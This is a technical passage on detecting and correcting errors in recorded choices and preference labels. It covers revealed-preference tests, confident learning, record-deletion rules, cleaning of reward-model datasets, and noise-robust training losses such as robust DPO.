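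Aguiar and Kashaev test whether errors of a specified kind could reconcile the records with consistent choice. They have to restrict the errors, because large enough errors could explain any contradiction. For a Spanish household survey, they assume that people may misreport individual purchases but get total spending right on average. Studies that compared Danish and Swedish surveys with administrative data support this assumption. No such comparison existed for Spain, but Aguiar and Kashaev see no reason why Spanish households should differ. Their test therefore still depends on evidence from outside the survey, some of it from other countries.

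The survey followed 185 people living alone and 2,004 couples for four quarters each. The standard test rejected consistent choice for 84.3 per cent of the single people and 89.8 per cent of the couples. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for errors, they could no longer reject consistent choice for the single people, but they still rejected it decisively for the couples. They suggest that a couple's purchases can look inconsistent even if each partner is consistent, because the purchases combine two people's preferences.

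They also reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices and only 13 per cent passed the standard test. Price misreadings that averaged out could explain the failures, but slips of the hand that averaged zero could not. Misreading a price is a choice error, so the log may have been accurate despite the contradictions. The test applies to the whole group, so it can't identify a particular record as wrong.

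### Records that surprise a model

A probability method gives each record a probability and treats unlikely records as suspect. Programs usually report this as the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. In the running example, suppose a model with σ = 10 has learned from the four correct records. It gives the false record at p = 0.9 a probability of 0.04 (a loss of 3.1) and record 3, which is correct, a probability of 0.71 (a loss of 0.3). The false record at p = 0.65 has a probability of 0.35, so it hardly stands out.

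A false record is harder to find when the model has been fitted to it. Including the record at p = 0.9 raises the probability the model gives it to 0.17. Including the one at p = 0.65 instead raises its probability to 0.55, so the model gives the higher probability to the choice the agent didn't make. Large models can also memorise individual records. Analysts therefore use cross-validation, in which they divide the records into, say, four parts and score each part with a model trained on the other three.

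Agreement among several models is better evidence of an error than the loss from one. If five models of different designs all give a record a low probability, the record is more likely to be wrong than if the models disagree, since disagreement may only mean that the choice was close. However, models trained on the same file can all learn its errors. If one site reversed most of its records, all five models may learn the reversed preferences and flag the few correct records from that site.

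Probabilities for different labels can be hard to compare, because a model may be more confident about one label than another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, allow for this with a separate threshold for each label. Their free software, Cleanlab, carries out the method. For choices labelled "first" or "second", it works like this:

1. Use cross-validation to obtain the probability of each label for every record.
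2. For each label, average its probability over the records that carry it. This average is the label's threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "first" and 0.70 for "second".
3. Count a record as truly "first" if its probability of "first" is at least 0.80, and as truly "second" if its probability of "second" is at least 0.70. Leave out any record that reaches neither threshold. With many labels, a record may reach several thresholds, in which case the most probable label counts.
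4. Tabulate the recorded labels against these estimated true labels. The records for which they differ are the suspected errors.
5. Scale the counts up to the full number of records with each label, which gives an estimate of how often each label is wrong.

A record labelled "first" is a suspect if the model gives "second" a probability of 0.75, but not if the probability is 0.65, even though "second" is still the more likely label under the model.

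The method assumes that every item has one true label and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. Both assumptions are doubtful for preferences. An agent that is nearly indifferent takes each option about half the time, so neither label is the true one. If the options appear in random order, the second assumption is nearly equivalent to assuming that flips are uniform, which rules out errors concentrated in close choices or at particular sites.

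Northcutt and colleagues tested several versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 20 per cent of the labels at random. The versions found 86 to 96 per cent of the wrong labels, but only 64 to 70 per cent of the labels they flagged were wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, people checked 500 flagged labels and found a problem with 58 per cent of them. Not all of these labels were wrong, since a photograph may show two objects or fit two overlapping classes.

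Human checks of this kind can confirm that flagged records are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) combined confident learning with human checks on ten widely used test sets, none of them preference data, and estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public preference datasets used to train reward models.

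| Dataset | Source of labels | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios, but a flagged label only disagrees with a model and may still be correct. If a model's probabilities were unrelated to the labels, roughly half of the records would fall on the wrong side of the thresholds even if every label were correct. The share for SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit, is close to that at 48 per cent, so it may mainly show that the votes are hard to predict. Many of the HH-RLHF flags may reflect differences in taste, since Wu's participants often disagreed with that dataset's labels.

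Pan and colleagues' setup may also raise the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP. Their models score one answer at a time, but the original labels in both datasets come from comparing answers, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled.

A flag also doesn't show whether the error was in the recording or in the choice. Northcutt and colleagues' method flagged a product review in which the customer wrote that they had given five stars "under duress" and would rather have given three. The method correctly detected a mismatch between the text and the stars, but the customer had given five stars, so the record was accurate.

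### How many flags are right

The chance that a flagged record is wrong depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the good ones. It flags 40 wrong records and 95 good ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or 30 per cent, are right. Removing the flagged records would leave 865, of which 10, or 1.2 per cent, would be wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

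| Wrong records at the start | Flags that are right | Wrong records left after removing all flagged ones | Good records lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 99 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 95 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 80 |

The assumed rate of false flags is realistic. Northcutt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 imply that the default version of their method flagged about one correct label in ten. Two-thirds of its flags were right only because a fifth of the labels were wrong. If only 5 per cent of records were wrong, a detector that caught every error but also flagged 10 per cent of good records would be right in only 34 per cent of its flags. Flagging only 1 per cent of good records would raise this to 81 per cent, even if the detector caught only 80 per cent of errors.

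Flags are still useful for deciding which records to check against outside evidence. In the example, checking the 135 flagged records would find 40 errors, whereas checking 135 records chosen at random would find about seven. The analyst should also check a random sample of the unflagged records, since the flagged ones alone don't show how many errors the detector missed.

The good records that a detector flags tend to be unusual ones, because a model learns what is typical and gives a low probability to a real choice that few other people would make. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which excludes suspect records during training, relies on correct records being more consistent with similar ones than false records are. In the review data, Northcutt and colleagues found that most flags looked reasonable, except those on sarcastic reviews. One customer gave a single star and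 wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the method classified as a five-star review.

Suppose 5 per cent of a shop's customers have a taste that the model can't predict from anything else in the records. A detector that flags 10 per cent of good records overall might flag every record from these customers and only about 5 per cent of everyone else's. If the analyst removed all the flagged records, the file would contain no records of these customers' preferences. A model trained on the remaining records would give those preferences an even lower probability and flag any new examples with more confidence.

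An analyst with enough records of each person can reduce this risk by fitting a separate model to each one, so that an unusual but steady taste no longer looks surprising. With fewer records, the analyst can compare the share of flagged records across people before deciding whether to delete, down-weight or correct any. If nearly all of one customer's records are flagged and they are consistent with one another, the customer may have an uncommon taste or the device may have reversed every choice, and a few planted items on that device can show which explanation is right.

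## Deleting records that conflict

An empty feasible region shows that at least one record must be deleted, but not which one. In the running example, the false record of the sure outcome at p = 0.9 contradicts records 2 and 4, which are both correct. The analyst can end the conflict by deleting either the false record or both correct ones, and needs a rule for choosing between these options.

### Suspecting a single record

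Hansen and colleagues developed a rule for noisy records that arrive one at a time. A conflict then begins with the latest arrival, but the latest arrival may be correct. A false record can go unnoticed if it describes a rare situation, or if it arrives before there are many records to contradict it. The rule therefore starts with a search called "oldest first":

1. Remove the oldest record's inequalities.
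2. If the region is still empty, put them back and try the next oldest record.
3. If the region is no longer empty, delete that record and stop.

The records were consistent before the latest one was added, so if deleting an older record doesn't resolve the conflict, deleting the latest one will. If a record describes several choices, the rule deletes all its inequalities together.

In the running example, the program removes records 1 to 4 one at a time and puts each one back because the conflict remains. Records 2 and 4 both contradict the false record, so removing only one of them doesn't resolve the conflict. The program then removes the false record, which restores the region of 0.5 to 0.7 and gives an estimate of 0.6.

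If record 4 did not exist, removing record 1 would still have no effect, but removing record 2 would leave only lower bounds and end the conflict. The program would therefore delete record 2, a correct record, and keep the false one. The region would then run from 0.9 to 1, and the estimate would be 0.95. Searching oldest first causes this mistake whenever removing a single record older than the false one ends the conflict. If two older records independently contradict the false one, removing either leaves the other in conflict with it, so the search continues to the next record.

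"Newest first" tries removing the record that arrived last and deletes it if that ends the conflict. It would delete the false record at p = 0.9 with or without record 4. If the conflict remains, the program deletes the record it was processing when the region became empty. The conflict can remain because a new record can change the program's guesses about unobserved choices.

Newest first fails when the false record is already in the file. Suppose a false record of the sure outcome at p = 0.65 has entered without causing a conflict. The agent then truthfully takes the lottery at p = 0.62, which implies that x is at most 0.62. Newest first deletes this correct record and every later one that contradicts the false record. Oldest first would delete the false record, because removing any older record does not end the conflict.

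Hansen and colleagues combine the two searches, using oldest first for a set number of conflicts and newest first after that. The limit can matter a good deal. In the example without record 4, oldest first has deleted record 2 and kept the false record. Suppose the agent next truthfully takes the lottery at p = 0.75. With a limit of two, oldest first runs again and this time deletes the false record, so the region becomes 0.5 to 0.75 and the estimate 0.625. With a limit of one, newest first deletes the correct record, and the estimate can never fall below 0.9, however many correct records follow.

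A higher limit gives the program more chances to remove early errors, but also puts more correct records at risk each time a false one arrives. According to Hansen and colleagues, the best limit depends on how often noise and wrong guesses cause conflicts, which varies by application.

### Rules for changing preferences

Hansen and colleagues' rule for utilities that have drifted or shifted also starts with the oldest record, but it deletes records one after another, without restoring any, until the region is no longer empty. FLUF, the earlier method, has a version called "always guilty" that does the same with single inequalities. Only the last deletion is certain to have been necessary.

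FLUF's other rule, "innocent until proven guilty", deletes only inequalities that are demonstrably part of the conflict. When the region is empty, the largest sphere that fits has a radius of zero, and the inequalities whose boundaries pass through its centre are the ones in conflict. The program deletes the oldest of these and recalculates. Hansen and colleagues couldn't use this rule in their newer methods because every boundary passes through the trivial utility functions, so the rule would treat every inequality as part of the conflict.

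The table applies the four rules to the running example, with the false record as the latest arrival.

| Rule | Deleted, with record 4 present | Estimate | Deleted, without record 4 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | False record | 0.60 | Record 2 | 0.95 |
| Newest first | False record | 0.60 | False record | 0.60 |
| From the oldest onward | Records 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.95 | Records 1 and 2 | 0.95 |
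| Only inequalities in conflict | Records 2 and 4 | 0.95 | Record 2 | 0.95 |

An estimate of 0.95 would be right if the agent had changed its mind. Here the latest record is false, so the rules for changing preferences delete the correct records that contradict it. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments with drifting utilities, their methods kept, on average, only about ten of a possible 100 records.

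The analyst can also weaken records as they age instead of deleting them. In Hansen and colleagues' version, each inequality's negative coefficients shrink by, say, a tenth of their original size whenever a new record arrives. Record 2 implies 0.7 − x ≥ 0. After three more records, this becomes 0.7 − 0.7x ≥ 0, which allows any x up to 1. After ten, the inequality excludes nothing, so the program drops it. The simpler method of adding a growing constant to each inequality would not work. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number changes no choices, so the analyst could shrink any utility function until it satisfied every loosened inequality.

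Relaxation handles noise poorly because it weakens all the correct records and leaves the newest one, which may be false, at full strength. Suppose the fifth record falsely shows a choice of the sure outcome at p = 0.85. By then record 2 no longer restricts x, and record 4 has become 0.8 − 0.9x ≥ 0, or x ≤ 0.89. The region runs from 0.85 to 0.89, so the program reports no conflict and estimates x at 0.87. The false record then stays in the file until it has aged as well.

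Relaxation did help after a sudden change of preferences. When the simulated agent's utilities jumped after 100 records, the methods with relaxation performed well again within about five records, sooner than with deletion. Before the jump, they performed slightly worse than with deletion.

### A test with noisy records

Hansen and colleagues tested their noise rule on a simulated agent whose decisions they described with an influence diagram, a network with chance nodes for events, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for the values of outcomes. Arrows show which events and choices affect one another, and what the agent knows when it chooses. Their diagram had seven chance nodes, two decision nodes (one with four options and one with three) and 25 unknown utilities.

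They ran each method ten times with 200 records per run. Each record had a 5 per cent chance of being noisy. To make a noisy record, the program picked three of the nine chance and decision nodes at random and put each into a random state, possibly the one it was already in. If all states were equally likely, about 43 per cent of the noisy records would contain a wrong choice, which is about 2 per cent of all records, or four in a run of 200. The other noisy records had errors only in the situation they described, or had no errors.

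Hansen and colleagues tested the noise rule with two methods, Utility Iteration and Imputing by Comparison, which differ only in how they fill in unobserved choices. Their main measure was the expected utility of following the learned strategy, calculated with the agent's true utilities. With the rule, both methods started at 0.89, reached 0.99 after about 40 records and never fell much below that afterwards. In an experiment without errors, they had reached 0.99 after 34 and 32 records.

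They also ran Utility Iteration with its ordinary conflict rule, which deletes whichever record the program is processing when the region becomes empty. Its score reached 0.98 after 27 records, fell to almost 0.96, and then varied between 0.97 and 0.99. A single record was enough for a score of 0.89, so even this small drop undid about a fifth of the improvement since the first record.

Predictions of individual choices showed a similar pattern. With the noise rule, both methods correctly predicted about 99 per cent of the four-option decisions after about 30 records, and 98 per cent of the three-option decisions after 65. When the records contained no errors, the methods had needed 53 and 39 records respectively to reach 98 per cent on the three-option decisions. With the ordinary rule, accuracy on those decisions ranged from 90 to 99 per cent.

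This experiment compares two deletion rules, so it does not show whether deletion is better than keeping every record. The ordinary rule may be weak because of the order in which the program processes records. The program puts each new record at the front of its list. If it also works through the list from the front, it adds a new false record to the region before the correct ones, then deletes the correct records that contradict it. In the running example, this would remove records 4 and 2 and give an estimate of 0.95. Processing them in order of arrival would remove the false record and give 0.6.

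The noise rule seems to have deleted few correct records. The methods used at most 100 records at a time and held about 75 on average, the same as without errors. The average is below 100 because the file takes 100 records to fill. FLUF, which used its "always guilty" rule, held about 35. These averages don't show how many false records the noise rule deleted, since deleting all ten noisy records in a typical run would lower the average only to about 74.

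The result comes from one influence diagram and one noise rate, with an agent whose preferences never changed. Hansen and colleagues warn that the rule may show weaknesses in other domains or with more noise. The errors were also random, so false records seldom supported one another. If an app recorded every choice of the lottery above p = 0.8 as the sure outcome, the false records would be consistent with one another, and the oldest-first rule could delete a correct record that conflicted with them.

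Hansen and colleagues also propose a rule that can exclude a record without a conflict. The program would compare each new choice with the utility function learned so far, and ignore the record if the choice appeared to reduce the agent's expected utility by too much. In the running example, with x estimated at 0.6, the false record at p = 0.9 implies a loss of 0.3 and the one at p = 0.65 implies a loss of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude only the first. The researchers did not test this rule, and they note that it would be unreliable when there are few records or when preferences can shift suddenly.

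### Keeping the largest consistent subset

The oldest-first and newest-first methods require the order in which records arrived, which a stored dataset may not show. In 1985 the economists Houtman and Maks proposed measuring the size of the largest consistent subset of records, which does not depend on order. Finding that subset means deleting as few records as possible. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2014) point out in *Consistent Subsets* that researchers can then restrict the rest of their analysis to it.

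There is a statistical argument for this rule. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes and the recorder flips each choice independently with probability ε. A utility function that contradicts k of n records then has a likelihood of

ε^k · (1 − ε)^(n − k).

At ε = 0.05, each additional record that a utility function contradicts divides its likelihood by 19, so the most likely utility function is the one that contradicts the fewest records. This reasoning fails if errors are concentrated, because several false records from one faulty device may be little more evidence than one.

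The largest consistent subset may not be unique. In the running example the rule deletes the false record, but without record 4 it could just as well delete record 2. The problem is worse with the three drink purchases in the previous section, where the shopper appeared to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Deleting any one of them leaves a consistent pair. Without day 1 the shopper's favourite is coffee, without day 2 it is juice, and without day 3 it is tea. An analyst whose software returns only one largest subset could report any of these as the favourite without realising that the others were equally well supported. It is safer to find all the largest subsets and keep only the conclusions that follow from all of them.

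The rule also ignores the size of a contradiction, so a price that is wrong by ten cents can lead the analyst to delete a whole record. An index by the economist Hal Varian allows smaller corrections. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues describe it in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* as a version of Afriat's index with a separate e for each purchase. The analyst keeps these numbers as close to 1 as possible while removing all contradictions. Setting e to 0 amounts to deleting the record, so Houtman and Maks's rule is the special case in which every e is either 0 or 1. With coffee at $2.90 on day 1, an analyst using Varian's index would lower e slightly for that purchase and leave the other two values unchanged.

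Finding the largest consistent subset can take a lot of computation. Fifty records have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a million billion, which is too many for a program to test. Cherchye and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of records.

They do this by showing that any fast solution would also solve the independent set problem, a standard hard problem. Take a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The independent set problem asks for the largest group of points in which no two are joined. To turn it into a problem about purchases:

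1. Create one good and one purchase for each point. In purchase i, the shopper spends $1 on one unit of good i.
2. If points i and j are joined, let good j cost almost nothing at the time of purchase i, and good i almost nothing at the time of purchase j.
3. If they are not joined, let each cost $2 when the shopper buys the other.

Two purchases contradict each other exactly when their points are joined, because a join means that the shopper chose good i over good j when j was cheaper, and later chose j over i when i was cheaper. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest group of points in which no two are joined. Cherchye and colleagues add that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee a consistent set that is at least some fixed fraction of the largest one's size, such as half.

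These results concern the hardest cases, and many real datasets are manageable. In one experiment, 93 people each made 50 choices, and the economists who ran it could not calculate the measure for six of the participants. Heufer and Hjertstrand later calculated it for all 93 with two methods.

One method works only when there are two goods. In that case, any set of purchases that violates GARP includes two that directly contradict each other, so the program can count how many others each purchase contradicts. It deletes the purchase with the most contradictions, then recounts and repeats until no contradictions remain, with extra steps for ties. In rare cases it can miss the largest subset that satisfies GARP, but it took at most 0.4 seconds per person.

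The other method works with any number of goods. It gives each record a variable that equals 1 if the record is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and expresses GARP as a set of linear inequalities. Standard optimization software then maximizes the number of records kept. If it runs to completion, it always finds a largest subset that satisfies GARP. This took at most 3.3 seconds per person for 50 records, but the time could rise steeply for thousands.

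### Deletion in preference datasets

Deleting conflicting records does not suit the datasets that developers use to train reward models. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes choose the option they value less, so even a dataset without recording errors contains contradictions. An analyst who kept only a consistent subset would delete accurate records along with the false ones.

Deleting conflicting records would make the agent look more decisive than it is. Suppose the true utility difference is 1 and the flip rate is 5 per cent, so that 29 per cent of records show the agent choosing the less valued option. Without deletion, the learned difference is 0.89, a small underestimate. If a detector deletes half of the records of the less valued option, both flipped and accurate, the learned difference rises to 1.58, a larger overestimate. Deleting all of them would leave no finite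 estimate, since every remaining record would show the same choice.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. Eight of the methods delete suspect records, and five reverse their labels instead. In the main experiments, Yeh and Li trained Meta's language model Llama3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to recorded preferences without first training a separate reward model. They then scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns.

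| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if most of six reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete only if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Delete if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
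| Keep only 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deletion by majority vote had the highest score on all four datasets. Five methods of finding suspect records had both a version that deleted the records and a version that reversed their labels, and deletion scored higher in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons across the datasets. When a correct record is flagged by mistake, reversing its label makes it false, while deleting it only loses the record.

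However, the eight deletion methods lowered the score in 13 of their 32 tests. One method, which selected records by how much the prompt helped a model predict the preferred answer, cut the score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 3.97. Deleting the records on which GPT-4o disagreed raised the score on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66.

The result for unanimous votes on PKU-SafeRLHF is especially puzzling. Every record that all six reward models reject is also rejected by most of them, so the unanimous rule deletes a subset of what the majority rule deletes. The score was 6.32 with nothing deleted, 3.27 with this subset deleted, and 8.48 with the larger set deleted. If the scores depended only on how many wrong labels remained, deleting the subset should have scored between the other two. Yeh and Li report these averages without margins of error, so some of the difference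 may be chance variation between training runs.

The best share of records to delete is also unclear. For two of the methods, Yeh and Li varied the share from 10 to 40 per cent and concluded that 20 to 30 per cent was best, but the average scores do not always fit that range. On UltraFeedback, deleting the records with the smallest reward margins lowered the score at every share, from 4.11 without cleaning to 3.99 at 10 per cent and 3.73 at 40 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the other method did best at 10 per cent. The main comparison uses the best-performing share for such methods, which overstates how well they would work in practice, because an analyst with a new dataset would not know that share in advance.

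Majority-vote deletion usually raised the average score in other settings too. With Llama3-8B, it did so in 30 of 32 combinations of training method and dataset. The worst exception was HelpSteer2 with contrastive preference optimization, an alternative to DPO, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. With four other language models trained by DPO, deletion raised the score in 11 of 16 cases. The five falls were small, and all were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training records, compared with about 160,000 in HH-RLHF, so deleting correct records may do more harm there.

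Yeh and Li's other measure is more favourable to cleaning. It is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's answer better than the uncleaned model's or tied with it. Because ties count in the cleaned model's favour, it can score above 50 per cent without being any better than the uncleaned one. In the HelpSteer2 case where the average score fell to 4.31, the cleaned model still won or tied on 70.5 per cent of prompts.

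A higher score does not show that the deleted records were wrong. The method in the last row of the table keeps 6,000 prompts with many topic tags and does not use the labels. On HH-RLHF it discarded more than 96 per cent of the data, and the score rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 records that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged records had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Part of the benefit therefore came from removing uninformative comparisons, which are not recording errors.

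The evaluation may also favour the majority vote because reward models determined which records to delete and also scored the result. If the models all give higher scores to a certain style of answer, deleting the records that contradict it will raise the score even if the people who made those choices meant them. Two other reward models gave similar rankings, but they could also score that style more highly. People compared answers to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, and their verdicts largely agreed with GPT-4o's. This tested GPT-4o as a judge of answers, not whether the deleted labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't count the wrong records each method found or the good ones it deleted. They suggest building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

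## Keeping every record and correcting for error

Deleting suspect records also removes correct ones, and it can make an agent look more decisive than it is. An analyst can instead keep every record and fit a model that includes a probability that each one is wrong. The analyst then doesn't have to decide which records are false, but does have to assume or estimate how often errors occur and whether they are more common in some kinds of record.

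### Assuming a less reliable chooser

The simplest correction is to attribute all the errors to the agent. Nielsen and Jensen do this by interpreting inconsistent behaviour as random deviation from a true utility function. They propose two algorithms, one that learns from a batch of observations and one that adapts as preferences change. They report that both converge towards the true utility function even with very few observations.

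In a Bradley–Terry model, an analyst can allow for more deviation by lowering the scale factor σ, so that the agent discriminates less sharply between options. Researchers who infer rewards from human feedback call σ the rationality coefficient and often set it to 1 or another fixed value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether estimating σ from data works better than fixing it. They first asked a person to make choices that served a given reward function. Since σ was then the only unknown, they took the value that made those choices most likely. They then used this value to infer other reward functions from the same person's choices.

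Most of the tests were simulations in small grid worlds, with 20 responses used to estimate σ and five to infer the reward. When the simulated people chose erratically, decisions based on the fitted σ were much better than those based on the default of 1, and about as good as those based on the true σ.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting σ too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the agent mistakenly takes an option worth 1 less than the alternative. Under the true utility function, this choice has probability 0.27 at σ = 1 but only 0.007 at σ = 5. A program set to σ = 5 may therefore reject the true function because of one mistake. If σ is set too low and the agent makes no mistakes, the true function is still among the most likely, although the inference is less certain.

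Fitting σ worked less well for biased agents. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future, judged an experience by its most intense moment, or were too optimistic about outcomes. Fitting σ improved decisions in the first two cases but not the third, and the results were often still much worse than those of a program that knew the exact bias. In a study with seven real people, fitting σ helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, where the participants chose almost perfectly.

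If the same recorder logs the choices used to estimate σ, the estimate also reflects recording errors. But a lower σ can't undo the uneven compression that flips cause. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, choices with a true difference of 1 would give an estimate of 0.78. Dividing by that estimate would correct a true difference of 4, which looks like 2.05, to only 2.64. Choices with a true difference of 4 would give an estimate of 0.51, which would inflate a true difference of 1 to 1.52. Rescaling would also leave the false ranking of the single good and the bundle of three unchanged, because it multiplies both learned values by the same factor.

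### Correcting for a known flip rate

An analyst who knows the flip rate can undo the compression by rearranging the earlier formula, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)s, to recover the agent's own choice probability s from the recorded share q:

s = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose 88.6 per cent of the records show the first option and ε is 0.10. Then s is 0.786/0.8, or about 0.98, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a utility difference of about 4.

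An audit or duplicate recordings can provide an estimate of ε, but the estimate may be slightly wrong. The table shows the learned differences for several assumed values of ε when the actual flip rate is 0.10.

| True difference | No correction | Assuming ε = 0.05 | Assuming ε = 0.10 | Assuming ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.56 | 4.00 | No finite value |

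In the last cell, the formula gives s = 0.766/0.76, which is more than 1 and so can't be a probability. A fitting program would make the utility difference as large as its settings allow. It is therefore safer to assume a flip rate that is too low, which leaves some compression, than one that is too high. This mistake affects close choices much less.

Impossible values can also appear when ε is correct, because the observed share varies by chance. If the true difference is 4, 100 records of a choice have a 40 per cent chance of showing the better option at least 90 times, which makes the corrected probability 1 or more. The analyst can limit the range of the utilities, or fit one model to many different comparisons so that the other comparisons constrain the estimate.

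The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the chance variation in q. For near-even choices, the number of records needed grows by the earlier factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 6.25 at 30 per cent. The increase is larger for one-sided choices. At a true difference of 4, a flip rate of 10 per cent multiplies the number of records needed by about nine, because the share would hardly vary without flips.

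The analyst can build the flip rate ε into the likelihood, instead of correcting one share at a time, by replacing each record's probability s with ε + (1 − 2ε)s. In the running example, the false record at p = 0.9 moved the estimate of x from 0.59 to 0.74. Setting ε = 0.10 in the likelihood brings the estimate to 0.67, removing a little under half of the distortion. Halving σ from 10 to 5 instead would give 0.75, slightly worse than no correction. The flip rate works better here because it keeps every record's probability from falling below ε, so a single false record can't nearly rule out the true value by itself.

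### Corrected losses for language models

Developers of language models usually make such corrections in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If Δ is the utility difference in favour of the answer recorded as better, the ordinary loss is

ℓ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in many of Yeh and Li's tests, each answer has the score

β · log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model),

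where β is a constant. Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) developed robust DPO for a known, uniform flip rate. Its loss, L, has to equal the ordinary loss on the correct record when averaged over possible flips. A flip turns Δ into −Δ, so the requirement is

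(1 − ε) · L(Δ) + ε · L(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ).

The same equation must hold with −Δ in place of Δ. Solving the two together gives

L(Δ) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, has a similar formula but a very different effect. Its loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ).

Label smoothing trains the model as though a further share ε of the records had been flipped. It keeps the model from becoming too certain about any comparison, which can help if the model would otherwise memorise false records. But it also shrinks the inferred utility differences, which the recording errors have already shrunk. If the flip rate and ε are both 10 per cent, a true difference of 4 is inferred as 2.05 without smoothing and 1.44 with it.

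*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods by how strongly each record affects training. The table applies the paper's formulas to a choice with a true difference of 6 and ε = 0.10, and gives each record's pull on the learned difference.

| Method | Pull of a correct record | Pull of a flipped record |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0025 up | 0.9975 down |
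| Label smoothing | 0.0975 down | 0.8975 down |
| Robust DPO | 0.1275 up | 1.1225 down |
| Flip rate in the likelihood | 0.0022 up | 0.0194 down |

Robust DPO and the likelihood method, which includes the flip rate in the likelihood, both recover the true difference from enough data, because the upward and downward pulls on the estimate cancel on average at that value. Robust DPO achieves this by strengthening the pull of correct records, whereas the likelihood method weakens the pull of flipped ones.

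Robust DPO can be unstable when there are few records of each comparison. Each record pushes up the estimated difference between its two answers, and the strength of that push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 here, however large the difference already is. Most preference datasets contain only one record of each pair of answers, so there may be no contrary record of the same pair to stop the difference from growing.

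### When the flip rate is unknown

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) estimated the misclassification rate together with the choice model, instead of assuming a rate in advance. This is possible because flipped records shrink large utility differences more than small ones, so the inferred difference between options A and C no longer equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

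Suppose the true utility difference is 2 between options a and b and 2 between b and c, so it is 4 between a and c. With 10 per cent of the records flipped, the uncorrected differences are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05, and the first two no longer add up to the third. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.05 narrows the gap, with the first two adding up to 3.29 and the third equal to 2.56. The sum matches the third difference only at ε = 0.10, so the analyst can find both the flip rate and the utilities from the same records.

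This estimate requires some easy choices. If the true differences were only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the first two learned differences would add up to 0.320 and the third would be 0.318. The analyst would need an enormous number of records to detect so small a discrepancy. The estimate also depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right, because anything else that stops the differences from adding up will look like recording error. Like all estimates from choice data alone, it can't distinguish the recorder's flips from the agent's lapses of attention.

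Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating the flip rate. They use a symmetric loss, for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is always the same constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ), where K is 1. With uniform flips, the average loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(Δ) + εK.

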